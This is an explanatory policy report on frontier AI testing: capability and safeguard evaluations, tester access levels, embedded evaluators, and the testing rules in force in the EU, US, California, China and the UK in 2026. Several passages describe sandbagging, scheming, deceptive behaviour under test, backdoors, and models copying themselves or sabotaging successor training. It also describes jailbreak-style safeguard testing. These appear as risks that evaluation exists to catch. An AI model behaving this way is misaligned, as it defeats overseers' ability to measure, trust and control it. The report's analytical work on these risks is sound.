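# Who should test advanced AI systems before the rules mature: company safety teams or public regulators

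## What testing an advanced AI system involves and who does it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that develop these models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the protections against misuse. A few government offices and a small number of nonprofits and private firms test some of the same models, mostly by agreement with the developer rather than by legal right. According to Brundage (2026), AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate financial statements do.

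Governments are still writing binding rules, and people disagree about who should be the main tester until then. Some favor the companies' own safety teams, some favor public bodies, and some favor independent evaluators under public supervision. Much of the disagreement depends on how testing works in practice, especially how much of the model testers can see and who reads the results.

### Kinds of test

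A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, often uses "capture the flag" challenges for this. As UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains, testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system, then give the model a set of software tools and let it try to find the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't, but interpreting the score is harder. Testers compare it with the scores of people and other models. They also have to consider that the model may have failed because of how they tested it, since better prompts, extra training or more tools can bring out an ability that a first attempt missed. UK AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before its methods came close to what a well-motivated person could get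 out of a system.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system behave dangerously so that they can find its faults before others exploit them. UK AISI's experts may break a crime into steps and ask the model for help with each one, or they may start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Red-teaming takes a lot of human effort, so it covers less than automated testing, and the experts usually try each scenario only once.

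A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections work. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, called classifiers, that block suspicious questions or answers. A tester might take a request that the protected model refuses, keep disguising it until an answer gets through, and report the method to the developer, who can then fix the weakness.

The terms overlap. Red-teaming is a method that UK AISI uses to test both capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the word only for attacks on safeguards, and uses "expert probing" when specialists judge how useful a model is. For example, OpenAI invited specialists to work through their own biological scenarios with GPT-5 and score how far a novice could get with the model's help.

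An audit is broader than a test of one model. The auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, which may be the developer's own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this for the section on the risks of automating AI research in a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a lot of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Prompting a model could hardly have settled whether it had. Other audits examine how a company manages risk, or whether an intruder could steal its software and data. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) call these governance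 and security audits in *Public vs Private Bodies*, where they also use "audit" to cover model tests.

### What a tester can see

Suppose a tester asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus and gets a useless answer. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse to share it. A filter may have cut the answer off. The model may also have underperformed because it detected a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. The tester's access determines how many of these explanations they can rule out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels.

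With black-box access, the tester sends in questions and reads the outputs. The developer can make these tests more informative by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse. A useless answer from that version is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The developer can also show the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which may reveal a refusal or deliberate underperformance. But the tester can't cover the enormous range of possible inputs. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 1,000 times has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

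Grey-box access adds some tools and some inside information. The tester may get log-probabilities and use them to calculate how likely the model was to write a particular answer. The tester can then measure how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear, but only if they have thought of that answer. The tester may also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on chosen data, which can reveal abilities that prompting does not.

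White-box access lets testers examine a model's internal workings. They can read its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes), look for signs of deception in them, and alter them to see how the model behaves. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside testers increasingly need this access because models can now often distinguish a test from real use. A deceptive model that can do so could look harmless in every black-box test and behave differently afterwards.

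Even full access to a model does not include information about the company's procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on these procedures, such as whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where the model is running. So Charnock and colleagues treat information separately from model access. What a company shares can range from little more than an assurance, as when OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results, to full test reports and transcripts.

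Testers also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations, yet UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators who have a few weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a leaked list of successful attacks would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with precautions already common in other industries, such as having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

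### Designing, running and judging a test

Stein and colleagues divide any audit or evaluation into three steps to work out which parts public bodies should take on. For a set of exam-style questions about chemical weapons, the first step is to design the test, which means choosing which danger to test for, writing the questions and deciding what score would be alarming. The second is to collect the evidence by running the model through the questions, which can take substantial engineering work. The third is to judge the evidence, decide whether further tests or corrections are needed, and write the report.

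One organisation can do all of this, or different organisations can do different steps. The outside teams that tested GPT-5 before its release applied their own methods and drew their own conclusions. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI designed and ran its own experiment to find out whether a malicious user could retrain the model into something dangerous, saying that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to do so. It then asked outsiders to review the methods and results. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. But the reviewers were judging evidence that the company had collected, which is a weaker check than collecting it themselves.

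The nonprofit Transluce has agreed to something similar. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Outsiders can also design tests and leave others to run them. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free software framework that anyone can use to build and run tests.

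### When testing happens

Testing can begin during training, when the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. Apollo Research argues that examining checkpoints could help catch scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is skilled at hiding its actions and testers cannot read its reasoning. An early checkpoint might not meet both conditions, even if the finished model would. Apollo concedes that scheming could also emerge in a way that nobody can detect at any point.

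The next point at which to test is before internal use. Developers use new models inside the company, often long before customers get them, so a test just before release comes too late to catch problems in that period. Apollo's examples are a model that starts running unauthorised copies of itself on company machines and one that tries to corrupt the training of its successor. Outsiders have only recently begun to examine this stage. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the risks of using them as agents inside those companies.

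The most familiar kind of testing takes place before release, on a finished or nearly finished model. Because time is short, UK AISI set out tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, and a large jump in ability calls for several weeks of expert red-teaming. The developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so customers may receive a slightly different version from the one outsiders tested.

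A model can become more dangerous after release even if its developer doesn't retrain it. The developer may connect it to web search or let customers fine-tune it, and other people may build better software for running it or find new ways around its safeguards. UK AISI lists such changes as reasons to test again.

### Who the testers are

Company safety teams test their own employer's models. They run the tests set out in the company's safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and how it will respond to particular results. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. When the company releases a model, it describes the tests in a report called a system card. Safety teams have the earliest and deepest access to the model, and everyone else's access depends largely on what the company allows.

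Public testers are government bodies, of which UK AISI is the best known. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed in 2026 and now abbreviated CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. They evaluate models before and after release, concentrating on severe risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, where a government may have secret information about threats that no company has. A regulator has legal power to demand information, set conditions or impose penalties, and a government body can test models without having that power. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion counted ten AI safety institutes or similar offices worldwide, of which only the EU's AI Office was a regulator.

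Independent evaluators are private or nonprofit organizations outside the developer. METR and Apollo Research study whether models might escape human control, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology that could be misused. These groups usually sign confidentiality agreements, and some take payment from the developer while others decline it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes that some outside assessments bring in specialist knowledge or add staff during busy periods of testing, so outside evaluators are not always there to check the company's claims.

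In the autumn of 2026, developers began to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part as a four-month project in which a team of six examines training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

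### What "main tester" means, and what makes rules immature

The main tester could be whoever runs most of the tests, whoever decides whether a model is released, or whoever is answerable if the testing was bad and someone gets hurt. At present, all three descriptions mostly fit the developer. Anthropic explicitly accepts the last role. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announces a joint programme with the consulting firm, says that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility."

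Different organizations can hold these roles. Stein and colleagues found that, for the security of radio devices in the United States, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies only judge the auditors. Somebody who wants the government to be the main tester of AI might therefore want it to hire hundreds of engineers, or might only want it to make the final decision on release. An argument against one of these demands may not apply to the other.

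The question is open because the rules are immature. Legislators may pass a law well before it takes effect, as they did with South Korea's AI law, which took effect in 2026. Other places have no duties yet. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

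Rules can also be in force without agreed standards. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, does not specify what that means in practice. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In its early account, UK AISI also judged the science of testing too immature for an outside test to certify that a system is safe.

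Finally, there may be nobody to enforce a duty. Most public testers have no power to compel a developer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that safety testing by outsiders depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that cuts a test short or turns an evaluator away may break a promise but faces no penalty from a regulator.

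## What the rules require at the end of 2026 and what they leave untested

Few rules require testing of frontier models. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and can fine those that don't. China requires companies to assess a chatbot before releasing it to the public, although the assessment mostly concerns the content the chatbot produces. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they must do only the testing their framework promises. The British and US federal governments test models when the developers agree.

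### Rules with penalties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes the most demanding duties. They fall on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, red-team it ("adversarial testing" in the Act), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

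Article 55 does not require an outsider to run the evaluation. The commitment to external testing is in the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which developers can sign to show how they will meet the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model alongside their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early on and could not find one. Because there are so few evaluators, the second exception could allow many models to skip external testing.

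The code, though detailed, also has limited legal weight. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it binds only its signatories. A developer can cite the code as evidence of compliance, but only an official "harmonized standard" would create a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to extend the code to every developer. Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, must still satisfy Article 55 but can choose another way to do it.

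The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, has powers that no other Western public tester has. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The Office can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. According to Schwab and colleagues, METR has a contract to help the Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk.

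These are powers to investigate, however. The Office does not routinely test general-purpose models before release, and a developer doesn't need its approval to launch one. Schwab and colleagues count one binding assessment that the Office performs before a product reaches the market, but it applies to certain systems built on general-purpose models, not the models themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines by such measures as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also explain how they use outside assessors.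 When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part, though they can comply by reporting that none did.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework, or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which California's attorney general can seek in court. This makes a voluntary promise to test enforceable, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The law sets no minimum list of tests and no score at which a company must stop. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who may act as an outside assessor or auditor.

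New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet bind developers at the end of 2026. In June 2025 the legislature passed a stronger version that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days for most incidents. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original ban would have given New York a legal ground for stopping a release, although the developer would still have run the tests.

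China does have such a ground, and it applies before launch. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can inspect the service and order a company that breaks the rules to suspend it. The technical standard for the assessment sets pass marks, which the European and American rules lack. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer.

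But the standard's risk categories mainly cover political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A model could pass by refusing the right questions and still have a serious ability to break into computer networks. The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal use.

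### Arrangements that depend on consent

The UK has a capable public tester, UK AISI, but no law on testing. According to Schwab and colleagues, UK AISI has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot make a company change a model because of a test result.

US federal policy rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new route of attack, which helps explain why its testing provisions deal only with hacking. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies first develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and choose a threshold. The director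 of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses it and so becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer that has volunteered then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

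The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which comes before general release. They are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. Under section 3(c), nothing in the testing provisions authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for releasing a model. Even if the NSA found that a model could break into almost any computer system, the order would give it no power to delay the launch.

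The administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported this on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what metrics it would use. Companies at a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public could not read it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had still not released them.

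It is therefore hard to tell how much testing the framework has produced. The NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency was still saying it wanted access to all models, which suggests it did not yet have it.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more dangers and more of a model's life, but it is just as voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to

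1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

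The third commitment does not require outsiders to test what a model can do, though it could easily be read that way. An auditor could fulfil it by checking only that the company's monitoring system raises an alarm when it should. Such an audit would cover only controls that the company itself chose. The accord might lead to more than this, since its wording allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor.

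The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check.

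Companies face no fine for missing any of these dates. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. The administration can still apply pressure. In October its task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company that wants federal contracts or the president's goodwill may take such a warning seriously, but it can't know in advance what consequences a breach would bring.

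| Regime | Who must test | Who may test from outside | Public body that can stop a release | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office, by right, in an investigation | AI Office, once the model is on the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of many public services, mainly for content | Regulators, by right | Regulators | Warnings and suspension of the service |
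| California SB 53 | Large developers, as far as their own frameworks provide | Outsiders the developer invites | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, as far as their own frameworks provide | Outsiders the developer invites | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK arrangement | Nobody | UK AISI, by agreement | None | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 and August framework | Nobody | NSA and other agencies, by agreement | None | None |
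| White House accord | Signatories, by promise | An auditor the company hires | None | None |

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer of their own and must deal with models from foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills written by 30 July 2026 in twenty such "middle powers", including the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. They broke these into individual provisions and recorded who each one applies to and whether it is binding.

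The paper identifies 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI across sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. Four of those six require some kind of evaluation, and two of the four, the EU's Article 55 and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. The paper is not quite consistent about the South Korean provision, since its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Either way, at most two of the sixteen jurisdictions legally require developers to evaluate their models.

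The provisions that call for evaluation usually leave it to the organisation being evaluated. Ninety of the 136 allow self-assessment, thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some allow either. Most that mention safety testing specify neither the benchmark nor the result that would count as a failure. Only two provisions in the sample call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the question that matters most for biological weapons. Four cover whether people can stop or override a system, and three of them come from a single framework for government agencies in New South Wales.

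The counts describe what governments have written and are a poor guide to how much testing takes place. A long strategy document can contain a dozen provisions and change nothing, while Article 55 counts as one provision and applies to every major developer that sells in Europe. UK AISI does a great deal of testing under provisions that bind no developer. Japan compels some testing through its purchasing rules, because companies that want to sell generative AI to the government must meet its testing requirements.

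Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Governments have been building the ability to test faster than they have been requiring developers to submit to tests. Making public bodies the main testers would therefore require new laws in most of these places, as well as more engineers. Bills in Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya would create binding duties on developers, but none has passed. Experts in Chile told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect Chile's bill to go further in its present form.

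### One model from training to release

Suppose a California company with several billion dollars in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has signed the EU code and the White House accord, and it plans to release the model in the United States and Europe in mid-December 2026. During training the model becomes good enough at virology to help a novice make a dangerous virus, and nobody knows this yet.

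Halfway through training, the company saves a checkpoint. California law already requires it to have a published framework, and it must run biological tests at this stage if the framework promises them. If the framework promises them only before release, the company can carry on training. It must also notify the European Commission that the model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, but this does not require a test. It has voluntarily committed under the EU code to run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, and under the accord to monitor the model during training. No outsider tests the model at this point unless the company invites them to.

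The company then gives the model to its own engineers. SB 53 requires the company to cover the risks of internal use in its framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. Engineers may therefore have used the model for weeks before any official reads about it in the company's summary. Embedded evaluators might be on site by now, but only at the company's invitation.

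About a month before the planned launch, the company may offer the model to the federal government. If it does, the NSA measures how well the model hacks. The order's benchmark does not cover virology, this model's most dangerous capability, so even flawless NSA testing would not measure it. UK AISI or CAISI could test for it under a separate agreement. The trusted partners then receive the model, and no American rule requires a further test first.

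At release, some testing becomes compulsory. To sell in the EU, the company must have evaluated and red-teamed the model and assessed its systemic risks, including the risk that it helps people make biological weapons. As a signatory of the code, it should also have brought in external evaluators, unless one of the exceptions applies, and sent the AI Office a report on the model. In California it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If the company postponed the European launch, as developers sometimes do, Article 55 would not yet prevent it from selling the model in the United States with only the tests in its own framework. The accord's auditor might not have started work, since the deadline for hiring one is two weeks after the release.

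Once the model is on sale, the AI Office can demand access, test it and have it withdrawn from the European market. California can penalise the company for breaking its own framework or hiding an incident, but SB 53 gives the state no power to take the model off the market. The company must report most critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. If the company substantially modifies the model, California requires a new report. If customers find a better way to get information about viruses from the model, the EU code commits the company to update its assessment, but SB 53 sets no date for another test.

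### The gaps

The example exposes seven gaps, some of which remain even when a developer does everything it has promised.

1. No outside test is compulsory at any stage in the United States under SB 53 or federal policy. In the EU, external evaluation depends on the code of practice, which developers can decline to sign.
2. A developer can use a model internally before anyone outside has examined it. California receives summaries of the company's own assessments, and the accord relies on the company's own monitoring.
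3. The federal benchmark covers hacking only. Outside tests for biological and chemical dangers, or for a model's tendency to escape control, depend on separate agreements with the developer.
4. No Western rule defines a failing result for a dangerous ability. Developers set their own thresholds under SB 53. The NSA's threshold is secret, and crossing it leads to a request for access and not to a halt.
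5. No US public body has a power to stop a release because of a test result. The EU can act once a model is on its market, by which time people elsewhere may have been using it for months. If the developer has published the model's parameters, people will have copies that no regulator can recall.
6. Smaller developers face much lighter duties. A company with less than $500 million in revenue can train a model above California's computing threshold without publishing a framework or a summary of its risk assessments. It could also stay outside the accord and the federal tests.
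7. Bad results may never reach anyone who can act on them. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the middle powers' provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

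## The case for company safety teams as the main testers

People who want companies to remain the main testers think that, until standards settle, the developer's safety team should choose the tests, run them and decide what the results mean for a release. They rarely want the testing done in secret. They think outsiders should help where the developer finds them useful, and that the developer should answer for the outcome.

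The developers' own Frontier Model Forum defends a version of this view, writing that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety work. Others hold it because they oppose government approval of models. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, thinks it is up to developers to make their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", a remark that Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes critically.

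Some heads of leading companies want more outside control than this. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers police themselves under federal supervision. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly asked Congress for rules covering every frontier developer, although Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside his own company.

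### How the companies' process works

The Forum describes a process with two stages, both run by internal teams. In the capability assessment, the team asks whether a model has crossed a threshold linked to severe harm, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds protections. In the mitigation assessment, the team then tests whether the protections work and whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. That depends partly on who will use the model, so a model could be acceptable for a few vetted laboratories but not for the public.

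Outside assessors can support either stage in three ways:

- They can confirm the company's work by rerunning its tests, checking that the tests measure the right thing, or checking that the conclusions follow. A biology quiz, for instance, might measure textbook microbiology and reveal little about whether a model could help build a weapon.
- They can test the model with methods of their own, including attacks on its safeguards. The Forum calls this "robustness".
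- They can add specialists or staff to the company's own team.

The developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them. The Forum also recommends giving assessors only the information they need.

The first stage is the weak point, because if the internal team wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, nothing triggers the second stage. The Forum itself reports that rerunning a company's tests often turns up coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change with small differences in wording. That is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the tests when a model falls just below the threshold.

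### Knowledge of the model

The argument from knowledge is that good testing requires a detailed understanding of the model and deep access to it, that the developer has the most of both, and that outsiders can't get as much without serious cost or risk. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, wrote in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that there is "no substitute for internal model evaluation", because internal researchers know the model's design and can examine it more deeply than someone sending it questions from outside.

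Developers know best what data went into training their models, which earlier versions misbehaved and what fixes they have already tried, but they aren't necessarily the best judges of the dangers. The Forum concedes that companies may lack the data or expertise to test in highly specialised or classified areas. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, write that users, not the firms, discovered notable flaws in language models. Companies can also be slow to notice events on their own systems. Just Security describes two breaches that the AI company involved noticed only days or weeks later.

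The third premise is the weakest, because developers largely decide who gets access. If an embedded team from METR can read the same documents and query the same unreleased model as an employee, much of the company's advantage disappears. Its staff still have the experience of building the model, but outsiders can learn some of what they know by asking them.

### Testing during training

A company can test a model early enough to change how it turns out, which an outsider who receives the finished model a week before launch cannot do. In the process Shevlane and colleagues describe, the company's team tests smaller or earlier models before a large training run to try to forecast what the new one will be able to do, then repeats the tests at regular intervals during the run. If the team finds something alarming, it can pause and investigate, change the data or the training tasks, or settle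 for a weaker model.

Probably the best argument for having companies run tests is that they can also make the repairs, since testing and repair have to alternate many times over a training run. But Shevlane and colleagues warn that repairs should fix the underlying problem and not just improve the model's scores on the available tests. Engineers who see the same failed questions every week may unintentionally train the model to pass those questions. A test that the engineers have never seen would catch this, and somebody else would have to write it and keep it secret.

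A company that can pause is not necessarily willing to. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about release dates, since a bad test result may force a delay. They also suggest that, once governance matures, an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run. The developer would still run the tests, but the auditor or regulator would decide whether the results were good enough to continue.

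### Staff and computing power

The third argument is that companies have most of the rare skills and computing power that frontier testing needs, and nobody can build an equivalent elsewhere before the rules mature. The Forum says few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a draft federal bill relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop.

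Critics of the companies accept much of this. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* concedes that private companies control most of the data and computing power an audit needs. But it argues that nobody can really enforce the rules if the only capable experts work for the companies being regulated.

The shortage is a strong reason to rely on company teams for the tests due next month, but a weaker reason to rely on them in three years. Companies hire most of the testers because they do most of the testing, so the shortage is partly a result of the present arrangement. Computing power is easier to share than people are, since a developer can run an outsider's test on its own machines. Reviewing results also takes much less computing than producing them, as the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment showed. In some fields, the companies themselves are short of staff.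 According to the Forum, they bring in specialist knowledge from outside more often than anything else.

### Responsibility for the risk

The last argument is that a developer that chooses to create a dangerous model and profits from selling it should, in fairness, do the work of making it safe and pay for it. If the government did the testing, taxpayers would be subsidising the product, and the company might treat a government pass as the end of its duty. Sacks makes a legal version of this argument, saying that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers and that an approval process should not supersede liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

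The principle that whoever creates a risk should pay for it is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle who should do the testing, because a government could charge developers a fee and spend it on its own testers. It is an even weaker reason to let companies judge the results. A factory that pollutes a river should pay for the cleanup and may well be the best party to do it, but few people would let the factory certify that the water was safe to drink.

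### Requiring a plan without prescribing the tests

Governments can require companies to test their own systems. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three ways for a government to regulate a risky activity. It can tell firms what technology or methods to use, set a result they must achieve, or make them plan how to control the risk. For AI, the first kind of rule might require a particular filter, and the second might require a model to refuse 95% of a set of questions, as China's standard does. The third kind, which they call management-based, would make the developer identify what could go wrong, choose suitable tests, act on the results and keep records for an inspector.

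American food regulation works this way. A meat processor must list the hazards at each stage of production. It identifies the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, checks that it stays within the limits, and corrects the process when it doesn't. The processor chooses the limits and methods and doesn't need the government to approve its plan in advance. But federal inspectors can read the plan and records, take samples, and penalise a company whose plan is inadequate.

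Coglianese and Lazer think this approach makes most sense when regulators can't easily measure the harm they want to prevent and firms or their technology vary too much for one method to suit them all. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI varies to an extreme degree because people can use one model for so many things. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* they give the example of a restaurant that uses a model to take orders. A regulator could write a sensible test for that, but if the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergies, the test no longer covers the use most likely to kill someone. A duty to keep looking for new hazards would cover that use, and would not go out of date when the technology changed. Advocates like the approach while standards are unsettled because the law can create the duty now and let the tests improve later.

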